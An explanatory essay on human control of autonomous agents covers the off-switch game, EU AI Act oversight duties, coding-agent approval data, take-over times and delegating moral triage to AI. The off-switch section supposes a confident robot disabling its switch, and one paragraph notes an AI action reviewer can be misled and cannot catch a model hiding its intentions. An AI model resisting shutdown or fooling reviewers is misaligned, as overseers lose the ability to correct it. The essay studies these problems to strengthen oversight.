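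Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and P(C) is the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore better when the robot is uncertain and the person tends to choose what is good. If the robot is certain, σ², which measures its uncertainty, is zero, and any chance of being overruled makes waiting worse than the best alternative.

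One example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person communicates preferences to the robot. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

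Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. The game also treats the person's choice as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

The main difficulty for a hospital is that the robot decides whether to stop based on its own assessment of itself and the surgeon. A stop button matters most when the robot is confident and wrong, but under the argument, that is when the robot has the least reason to wait. The hospital would therefore also want a stop that the robot's software cannot disable and that leaves the instruments in a safe position.

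The game is more useful for working out how to make the surgeon's answer worth waiting for. Suppose surgeons choose wrongly 30% of the time when they have forgotten the patient's wish, but only 10% of the time after a reminder. In the first example, the reminder raises the value of asking from 3.6 to 5.2, while acting immediately is worth 4. If an operator never sees requests before the timer runs out, good and bad actions both go ahead, so asking is worth the same as acting immediately.

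### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also have a stop button, or its equivalent, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't make the power to stop a system depend on the system's opinion of its supervisor, though it qualifies these duties with "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, so the makers of a surgical robot would still have to work out what it should do if stopped partway through an incision.

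The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it. A company whose surveillance drone recognised faces could hardly meet this requirement by letting a timer run out. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which may exempt many of the drones that raise the most serious questions.

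None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set their start date at 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, so the later date probably applies to surgical robots.

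Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought a surgical robot in early 2028 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, although the rules for medical devices still would. The Act does not cover military systems, such as the naval boats that van Tuijn and colleagues discuss.

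### How people supervise software agents

Much of the data on how people halt, resume and override agents comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands or change files. These decisions rarely raise a moral question like the one about the patient's wish, but a careless approval can let the agent delete somebody's work or expose private data.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong,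 which in the terms used above is a switch from vetoing to halting.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

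*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. These users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The two studies covered different people and may have counted questions differently, so it is hard to say how well coding agents recognise when they need a person.

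Users in *SWE-chat* also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished a turn. They did so in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted. Correcting afterwards is a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to undo, and Anthropic classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions as irreversible. In surgery performed by a robot, a correction made afterwards would often come too late.

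Asking permission for every action seems to work badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or pressure to deliver. But most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers one request each for a clearly dangerous command, placed among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

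Anthropic used these results to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people were paying less and less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same effect with repeated warnings.

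These figures affect whether the robot should ask permission in the off-switch game. Suppose the surgeon in the first example allowed 97% of good repairs and stopped 13.6% of bad ones. Asking would be worth about 4.09 points, barely more than the 4 points from acting immediately. If the surgeon stopped only 5% of the bad ones, asking would be worth 3.92 points, and the robot would do slightly better not to ask. Surgeons are presumably more careful than paid testers, but a robot that asked for permission at every step could weaken their judgement and so make asking less useful.

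Developers have responded by having a second AI system review the requests. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the agent's standing permissions and would once have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions and asked the user about the other 3.

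This leaves people with few enough requests to consider each one properly. But they depend on the reviewer to notice what matters, as the surgeon in the coactive pattern depends on the robot. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer has approved commands after people misled it, and that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

Asking people to review plans, and not only individual actions, may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This suggests that people engage more with a proposal when they can see its purpose. It doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous plan, because they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

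*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests usually show the command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful user may not know what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action. A surgical robot could address both points by asking for approval of the whole repair before the first cut, and explaining that the repair is irreversible and how it might affect the patient's later life.

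## The time and context a person needs to decide

A surgeon who gets a clear request to approve the whole repair still needs time to read it and think. In 2023, van Diggelen and colleagues argued that human control is meaningful only when people have enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. Three of the four patterns by van der Waa and colleagues require the person or the agent to predict moral decisions "in time", but they give no figures. A designer can check a particular case by adding up the steps:

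notice + stop + explain + deliberate + act ≤ time before harm

### The time budget

Suppose a blood vessel starts to bleed during an operation. Closing it would stop the bleeding but could leave the patient with less movement in one hand, so the choice is partly moral. Or suppose a surveillance drone films a passer-by who fits a vague description and will disappear into a station within a minute. Profiling him would take away some of his privacy, and someone has to decide whether the drone should do it.

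In the table, a person watching follows the human moral decision maker pattern, and a person on standby follows the coactive pattern. All times are in seconds and are invented.

| Step | Vessel, surgeon watching | Vessel, surgeon on standby | Passer-by, operator watching 12 drones | Passer-by, operator on standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 1 | Up to 110 | 2 |
| Stop, and call the person if necessary | 1 | 30 | 1 | 5 |
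| Explain | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Deliberate | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Act | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** | **64** | **Up to 134** | **45** |
| **Time before harm** | **30** | **30** | **60** | **60** |

The coactive pattern would not work for the vessel because the surgeon takes too long to arrive. Even if the robot explained the problem while the surgeon was on the way, the total would be 49 seconds. The supported pattern would work only if the robot could explain the problem within 8 seconds, the time left when the surgeon is already watching.

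The human moral decision maker pattern is too slow in the passer-by case. The operator watches each drone's video for 10 seconds in turn, so they may not return to this one for 110 seconds. With four drones, the longest gap would be 30 seconds, and the operator would have barely enough time to decide. Full delegation would meet both deadlines, but its speed is not evidence that the agent would choose well.

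Extending the deadline may be easier than hurrying the person. If the robot could press on the vessel to control the bleeding for five minutes, the surgeon on standby would have plenty of time. The drone could gain time by following the man, but filming him for longer would take away some of the privacy that the operator is deciding about.

### Situation awareness

In the vessel case, fetching the surgeon and bringing them up to date takes 45 of the 64 seconds. The surgeon arrives without situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's model divides into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

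Each part can include moral facts. The drone's operator may perceive that the passer-by has just left a building, understand that it is a clinic and that filming him would reveal something about his health, and project that a guard will stop him if the profile is wrong.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, gives several reasons why people who oversee automation tend to lose this awareness. They monitor the system poorly or trust it too much, get too little information from it, and become less engaged as it does more of the work. Automation also encourages people to turn to other tasks, and the coactive pattern is designed to free the surgeon to do so.

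The more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. The review calls this the "automation conundrum". For example, a surgeon who has to take over from a robot twice a week will stay in practice, but may not if the robot becomes so reliable that this happens only twice a year.

A clearer display helps only once the person is looking at it. In the virtual mission that van Diggelen and colleagues ran with eight soldiers, participants reported feeling less in control when a robot was out of sight, because they didn't know what it was doing.

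### How long drivers need

Researchers have studied this return to a task extensively in self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over in situations the car can't handle. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the request, or from the event that called for action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

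Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took about 1.3 seconds longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and about 1 second less if they had already taken over once in the experiment. They took about 1.4 seconds longer when they had more time available, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Take-over time therefore partly reflects how quickly people think they need to act, as well as how quickly they can.

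Individual drivers vary more than these averages suggest. According to EE World Online, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that the times typically have a long tail of slow responses. A car that allows only the average time would give many drivers too little time to take over.

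Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer. Using ten studies that recommended a time budget, they calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. That buffer depends heavily on which budgets the researchers chose to test, because in eight of the ten studies they recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. Very long budgets also have a drawback, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

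Drivers regain control of the car before they understand the road. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a hidden hazard, and they needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate it as well as people who had been driving all along. In SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a Dutch simulator study, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29% of the potential hazards when they had 4 seconds to take over, and at 47% when they had 6.

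A surgeon may likewise have both hands on the controls well before knowing enough to make a moral choice. A hospital that timed only how fast its surgeons took over would miss this delay. Surgeons' times would probably also vary widely, with those absorbed in another task taking longer.

The times measured in driving studies do not transfer directly to surgery. Drivers perform a practised action with an obvious aim, and the hazard is usually visible through the windscreen. A surgeon may need facts that no camera shows, such as what the patient said last month, and then has to weigh one value against another. Nearly all the driving studies also took place in simulators, where nobody could get hurt. Their figures are at best a lower limit on the time a surgeon needs to return to the task, and they cannot be used to estimate how long deliberation should take.

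Zhang and colleagues also warn that fast responses can be dangerous, since drivers under pressure sometimes brake or steer too hard. They add that the rare very slow responses cause the crashes. A hospital could rehearse handovers that include a real moral conflict, then base the time it allows on the slowest surgeons who still decided carefully.

### Deciding in the moment or in advance

When a moral problem would leave people too little time to decide, they can decide in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, and they use the term real-time control for cases where the person acts when the problem arises. In real-time control, the person can use all the facts, if the system communicates them, but may have almost no time to think. Prior control allows hours or weeks of thought, during which a patient, for example, can talk to the surgeon and the family, but everyone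 has to guess what the situation will be.

In 2025, van Diggelen and colleagues called the ability to make this guess well "anticipatory awareness". Projection in Endsley's model extends current events into the near future, such as predicting where a moving car will be in ten seconds. Anticipatory awareness goes further, because it means imagining situations with no direct connection to the present.

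Suppose a planner programs a drone to avoid sacred buildings in a village. If the village is as the planner expected, the planner has controlled the drone throughout the flight, even without intervening. If the drone meets a funeral procession the planner didn't expect, it still follows every order, but the orders rest on a mistaken picture of the village. Predicting the drone's path more skillfully would not have revealed the funeral.

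This account makes control depend partly on luck. Two planners could give the same orders on the same information, and only the one whose flight coincided with a funeral would have lost control. A more useful question for a designer is what the planner could reasonably have found out. A call to someone in the village might have revealed the funeral. For gatherings that nobody could predict, the planner could order the drone to climb whenever it detects a crowd, which requires much less moral understanding than recognising mourners.

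Time limits help as well. Suppose a drone encounters an unforeseen, morally important situation once every 20 flying hours on average. If these situations arise at random, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is about 10% for a two-hour flight and 39% for a ten-hour one. The two-hour limit on the Harpy, the radar-seeking weapon, helps its user in the same way.

Even when people foresee a situation, their instructions may not settle it. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of triage guidelines that favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones. These rules don't resolve the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one, so an agent facing it has to improvise, and its choice may conflict with the values of the person who instructed it.

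Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, which also saves time. If the patient had already agreed with the surgeon how much movement to risk, the surgeon would need only a few seconds to check that the agreement applied to the bleeding vessel.

### Five patterns of control

The 2025 patterns by van Diggelen and colleagues show how the demands on the person change as control moves away from the moment of action:

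| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person gives instructions that take effect at once | Situation awareness | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | Several people share the control | Situation awareness across the group | The Reaper, a large military drone |
| Prior | People prescribe the machine's actions beforehand | Anticipatory awareness | The Harpy |
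| Goal-based | People set a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipatory awareness and an understanding of the system | A car's navigation system |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate during joint work | Justified trust, and readiness to respond | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

In distributed control, no single person has to know everything, as long as the group does. The Reaper's pilot and sensor operator work side by side, with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst in contact from elsewhere. An operating team could work like this too, since a nurse who spoke to the patient may remember a wish the surgeon has forgotten. But sharing the work takes time, because four people form six pairs who may need to talk, and the nurse can only help if the surgeon hears about the wish before the cut.

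Goal-based control spares people from writing out every action, but they then have to predict how the machine will pursue the goal. They can do this without understanding its code. For example, someone who enters a destination into a navigation system only needs to know that it will follow roads and traffic rules.

The requirement is much harder to meet for the fictional weapons in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, small drones that are given a picture of a person's face and kill that person. Users would have to know how the drones behave when two people look alike, when the face is partly hidden, or when bystanders surround the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that hardly anyone could know this, and that trusting the manufacturer would not help, because the manufacturer knows nothing about the specific attack.

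Teaming allows people and machines to work separately and make contact when necessary. In one example, two robots search the dangerous parts of a building and alert two soldiers to a hidden compartment and an insurgent. The soldiers have less to do than if they steered the robots, but they can't give their full attention to something else. In 2025, van Diggelen and colleagues thought machines were not yet capable of this kind of teamwork. It also requires people to have enough experience with a machine to know how far to trust it.

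Control can differ in what people direct, when they direct it and who takes part. Each of these has three options, which makes 27 combinations, and the five patterns are a selection from them. In a car with lane assist, for example, the driver and the car steer together in real time.

Four conditions push designers away from real-time control:

- **Tempo:** events move too fast for people, as with hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks.
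- **Lost links:** signals fail underground or underwater, or an enemy jams them.
- **Silence:** a transmission would reveal the machine's position.
- **Scale:** there are too many machines to steer, as in a swarm.

Where these conditions make real-time control impractical, the alternatives can still be unsafe. A drone that loses contact over a crowded town needs good instructions more than one that loses contact over open sea, but its operator is less able to foresee what it will meet. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that the more indirect patterns of control are harder to use where unpredictability and risk are high, and they want a compelling reason for adopting one.

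Sometimes no pattern will work, and the only option left is to keep the machine out of that setting. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain." For example, the naval gun system Goalkeeper can fire at incoming missiles by itself, and crews use that mode in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Some systems may have no acceptable setting, which amounts to a ban.

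### Workload and the number of agents

People also need enough spare attention to use the time they have. An overloaded operator may answer every request without noticing which ones are moral decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that requiring a person to approve everything an agent does can overload them when time is short, so they lose the control that approval was meant to give them. Similarly, the soldiers in the virtual mission considered control important but did not want to get it by approving many of the robots' activities.

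Moral decisions can be tiring for reasons other than how many there are. In the triage experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants about "moral load", the effort of considering and applying moral principles. For example, participants rated whether they had made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. They reported a lower load when the agent triaged every patient on instructions given beforehand than when they worked alone or with the agent in either of the other designs. This could mean that prior control spares people needless distress or that they stopped thinking about the patients, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

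Each additional agent leaves the person less time for the others. Suppose every drone calls its operator once every 20 minutes on average, and each call takes the 38 seconds of explanation, deliberation and action in the earlier example. If calls arrive at random and the operator answers them in order, a standard formula gives the average wait:

W = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

Here, *s* is the length of a call and ρ is the share of the operator's time that calls take up.

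| Drones | Share of time on calls | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38% | 12 seconds |
| 18 | 57% | 25 seconds |
| 24 | 76% | 60 seconds |
| 30 | 95% | 6 minutes |

The decision about the passer-by took 45 of the 60 seconds available, so the operator can start on it up to 15 seconds late. With 12 drones, the average wait is just within that limit, though many calls will wait longer. With 24 drones, the operator is free almost a quarter of the time and may not seem overloaded, but the passer-by will often have gone before the operator can respond. Splitting the 24 drones between two operators would cut the average wait from 60 seconds to 12.

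The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the twentieth call takes no longer than the first. The operator has to forget one street and learn another each time, and may be tired. If the agents were of different kinds, the operator would also have to remember how much each one does by itself. The National Academies list managing several AI systems with different levels of automation as an open research problem.

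Too little work is also a problem, because attention drifts during long, uneventful watches. With a single drone, the operator would spend about 3% of the time on calls. According to the National Academies, periods of manual work can keep people engaged and preserve their skills. A surgeon could therefore operate by hand just before a likely complication. If the complication occurred, the robot would have less to explain because the surgeon would already know the state of the wound.

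## Letting the agent make the moral decision

When nobody can take over in time, only those who prepared the agent for a moral decision can influence that decision. The autonomous pattern relies entirely on this preparation. It requires eliciting people's values adequately, building them faithfully into the agent, and making sure the agent recognises moral decisions in time and understands what they imply. People also need a rule for when to state their values again.

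In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues called the pattern "impossible with the current state of the art", but their triage study a year later included a small working version with a scoring rule simple enough to check by hand.

### Turning a doctor's preferences into a rule

Van der Waa and colleagues' rule produced the tie over the last intensive care bed. It gives patients 1 to 3 points for their symptoms, and each preference in the doctor's questionnaire shifts the score by 0.25. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualify for intensive care, those with at least 1.5 go to the ward, and the rest go home. A preference lowers the score of everyone who doesn't fit it, while answering "no priority" changes nothing.

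Suppose the doctor favours people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A 70-year-old retired bus driver with no children arrives with severe symptoms, and a 40-year-old nurse with two children arrives with average ones. The table also includes two patients with the same personal details but different symptoms.

| Patient | Symptoms | Preferences | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver, severe symptoms | 3 | −1 | 2.0 | Ward |
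| Nurse, average symptoms | 2 | +1 | 3.0 | Intensive care |
| Like the bus driver, average symptoms | 2 | −1 | 1.0 | Home |
| Like the nurse, mild symptoms | 1 | +1 | 2.0 | Ward |

Each preference adds a quarter of a point to one patient and subtracts a quarter from another, which moves them half a point apart. Four preferences can therefore move them two points apart, as much as the difference between mild and severe symptoms.

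It is doubtful that the doctor meant this. The questionnaire asked whom to prioritise but not by how much, and the researchers chose the 0.25. Many doctors would probably have wanted their preferences only to decide between equally ill patients. For that, the weight *w* of each preference has to be small enough that the worst-placed severe case still scores higher than the best-placed average one:

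3 − 4*w* > 2 + 4*w*, so *w* < 0.125

With a weight of 0.1, the bus driver would score 2.6 and go to intensive care, and the nurse would score 2.4 and go to the ward.

Other moral choices are hidden in the rule. If the doctor favours only the under-60s and parents, the bus driver scores exactly 2.5 and gets intensive care. If the doctor also favours medical staff, the driver's score drops to 2.25 and he goes to the ward, even if no nurse needs the bed. As published, the formula has no term for free beds, so he would go there even if intensive care were half empty. When two patients tie for the last bed, the autonomous agent gives it to the first, although nobody asked the doctor whether ties should be settled by first come, first served.

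Van der Waa and colleagues kept the rule simple for the experiment and didn't propose it for hospitals. Its simplicity also makes these problems easy to find. Before switching the agent on, a hospital could show the doctor the cases of the bus driver and the nurse and ask whether the result was intended.

### Other ways to find out what people value

Choice experiments can measure how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, described pairs of invented kidney patients and asked people which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as how many dependents they had and how many years of life they would gain. A standard way to analyse such choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

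ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β<sub>F</sub>(A<sub>F</sub> − B<sub>F</sub>)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the person chooses patient A or B. A<sub>F</sub> and B<sub>F</sub> are the two patients' values for feature F, such as number of dependents, and β<sub>F</sub> is the weight the person gives this feature. If someone's weights were 0.4 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life gained, one dependent would count as much as four years of life gained.

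Like the triage rule, this model still adds up separate effects. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that triage choices are unlikely to follow fixed preferences about factors such as age and sex, because the factors interact. For example, a doctor might care whether a patient has children only if the children are young.

Every method leaves something out:

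| Method | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | People state whom they would prioritise | How strongly they feel, and any exceptions |
| Choice experiment | People choose between invented cases, and a model infers their weights | The reasons for their choices |
| Voting | A procedure combines many people's choices | Minority views, and often how strongly people hold theirs |
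| Learning from behaviour | The agent infers values from what people have done | The difference between what people value and what haste or shortage made them do |
| Value-sensitive design | Designers consult the people whom the system affects | Precision, because someone still has to turn the findings into a rule |

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's answers stay the same over time. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

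This makes it hard to decide when to ask again. Suppose a doctor departs from their usual answer to a hard case 20% of the time, at random. If the hospital asks twice, the two answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the doctor's values haven't changed. A hospital that rebuilt its agent after every changed answer would mostly be responding to random variation.

Some changes in people's choices reflect a real change of mind, but the choices alone don't show which ones. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An agent should ignore changes caused by tiredness but follow a considered change of mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The participants were laypeople judging invented patients,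 so doctors' answers may be more stable.

### The case for delegation

The argument from speed is that patients get worse while they wait, so a fast decision can save someone whom a slower, wiser doctor would lose. This holds only if the agent decides nearly as well as the doctor and nobody could have decided earlier. The second condition often fails, because the patient and surgeon can decide beforehand, and the agent can carry out their decision as quickly as its own. Speed therefore justifies letting the agent decide mainly in urgent cases that nobody foresaw, which are also the cases where previously stated values give the least guidance.

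Consistency is another supposed advantage, since a rule, unlike a person, gives the same answer every time. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that moral consistency is a public good only if the right answers are known in advance. The triage agent would send every patient like the bus driver to the ward, whereas a wavering doctor would send some of them to intensive care. Still, a consistent mistake is easier to find and can be corrected once for everyone, so consistency is valuable if somebody checks the results.

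Delegation is easiest to defend where the agent has no reliable communication link to a human. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of underground search and rescue. A robot that finds two trapped people and can free only one has to choose between them without consulting anyone. Its owners could avoid the problem by keeping it out of the tunnel, but then it would save neither person.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the broader argument that moral agents are inevitable because machines increasingly work where lives are at stake. They argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. For example, a system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator still decides what to do.

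They also dispute that machines need moral reasoning to avoid hurting people. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody calls these devices moral. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) similarly argues that machines can avoid moral mistakes without being moral agents.

This works when a safe option exists. A guard on a lawn mower has almost no drawbacks. But if a surgical robot closes a bleeding vessel, the patient may lose some movement in one hand, and leaving the vessel open may do more harm. No sensor can remove that choice, so designers can only make it in advance, leave it to a person, or keep the robot out of such operations.

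Some researchers hope that moral machines would refuse to be misused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond with the case of a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to escape a violent partner by car. A car that won't start when it detects alcohol would prevent drunk driving but leave her in danger. A more capable agent might take her situation into account, but only if it had information about the violence.

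They conclude that companies should not sell robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills until academics have studied the issues, and that supporters of such machines should have to justify them. This is reasonable for a surgical robot, which a surgeon can supervise, but less convincing for the robot in the tunnel, because withholding that robot also harms people.

### The case against delegation

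People disagree about moral questions, but an agent has to act on some particular set of values. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how an ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, by rating how strongly each option in a case served or violated four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and marking the right option. Because the program then looked for a procedure that explained every answer, it could imitate one ethicist but couldn't learn from two who disagreed.

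Patients already depend on the values of whichever doctor is on duty, as defenders of delegation can reply. But different doctors make different choices, while a widely used agent would apply one disputed answer to everyone. A better reply is that societies often settle disputed questions by a fair procedure without agreeing on the answer. A public body could set the triage weights after consultation, and people could object to them openly. This would make the agent's values more legitimate but no easier to turn into a rule.

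Another objection is that nobody would be responsible for the agent's decisions. It rests on the premises that someone must answer for a moral decision, that a machine cannot, and that no person made this one. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the premise that a machine cannot answer for a moral decision. *Moral zombies* argues that algorithms are not moral agents. It considers the objection that anything that acts like a moral agent is one, and replies in part that engineers may never build an algorithm that fully behaves like a human moral agent. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that even perfect imitation would not be enough, because a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and a machine only infers patterns.

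The third premise is easier to attack, because people chose the agent's values and switched it on. But several people contributed to sending the bus driver to the ward. The doctor stated the preferences, the designers chose the 0.25, and the hospital accepted the rule. Unless they agree beforehand who is responsible for which part, each can plausibly blame the others.

Delegation may also weaken people's moral skill. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins draw on Aristotle's view that people gain moral understanding through practice and need it to live well. If agents make the hard decisions, people get less practice. They present the loss of skill as a possibility, and people might still get enough practice elsewhere. But if people did lose skill, the agents would get worse too, because their values come from people. Doctors who no longer make triage decisions, for example, would have less experience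 to draw on when the hospital next asked what they valued.

### How good are language models' moral judgments?

Language models avoid some of the triage rule's problems because people can describe their values in ordinary words. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gave models triage scenarios with several defensible choices, each labelled with attributes such as fairness or utilitarianism. It used prompts to steer the models towards a chosen attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) lets users compare such settings for six attributes, though few doctors' values would fit neatly into six categories.

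Models also do well when people judge their written advice, as in Meincke and colleagues' comparison with an ethics columnist. Comparisons with philosophers are harder to interpret. On MoReBench, which supplied the philosophers' lists of what a good analysis should cover, 13 models scored an average of 70.9 out of 100. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standards. After two language models revised the criteria, the average rose to 89.3.

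Both of those models were also among the 13 scored. Their scores rose by about as much as the other models' did, so they probably didn't favour their own answers. However, broader criteria are easier to meet. Nobody scored human answers in the same way, so neither 70.9 nor 89.3 shows whether the models are better or worse than people.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons of models and human annotators on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority of annotators but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. If people delegate moral decisions to such a model, it may disagree with them about a new case even though it agreed with them about familiar ones.

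Models also differ from people in how they allocate scarce kidneys. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested each model 60 times on the same 14 choices. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. But Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, and the models in only 0.2–6%. The models also rarely chose the coin-flip option. Training them on a small number of human decisions often brought their choices closer to people's, but didn't fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

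Later models may err in the other direction. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) studied cases where patients' own behaviour had contributed to their need for treatment. When models reasoned at length, most held patients more responsible, as people do, but if anything they moved further towards allocating treatment at random. Randomising may be fairer than punishing patients for their habits, but if a hospital had asked its agent to follow its doctors' values, the agent would not be doing so.

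Models' moral priorities also depend on who appears to be making the decision. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), every model put justice first overall, but models gave more weight to the patient's autonomy and benefit when an individual or a team was deciding than when a committee was. Some of that shift is defensible, because committees and doctors have different duties. But the shift also means that one phrase in the agent's instructions could change how it treats a patient.

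### Rewording and cultural range

Models' moral verdicts depend more on the point of view from which a dilemma is told than on its superficial wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models released in 2024 and 2025. Superficial changes to a dilemma reversed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% range of inconsistency found when models were asked the same question again. Telling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3%. A surgical robot's decision might therefore depend on whether the surgeon or the patient's family wrote the account it relied on.

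Newer models also handle paraphrases well. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Changing people's demographic details altered GPT-5.5's verdict in two of ten scenarios, or one of ten when it reasoned at length. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), emotional framing reversed up to 20% of verdicts. More capable models were less affected, and human annotators showed no systematic shift.

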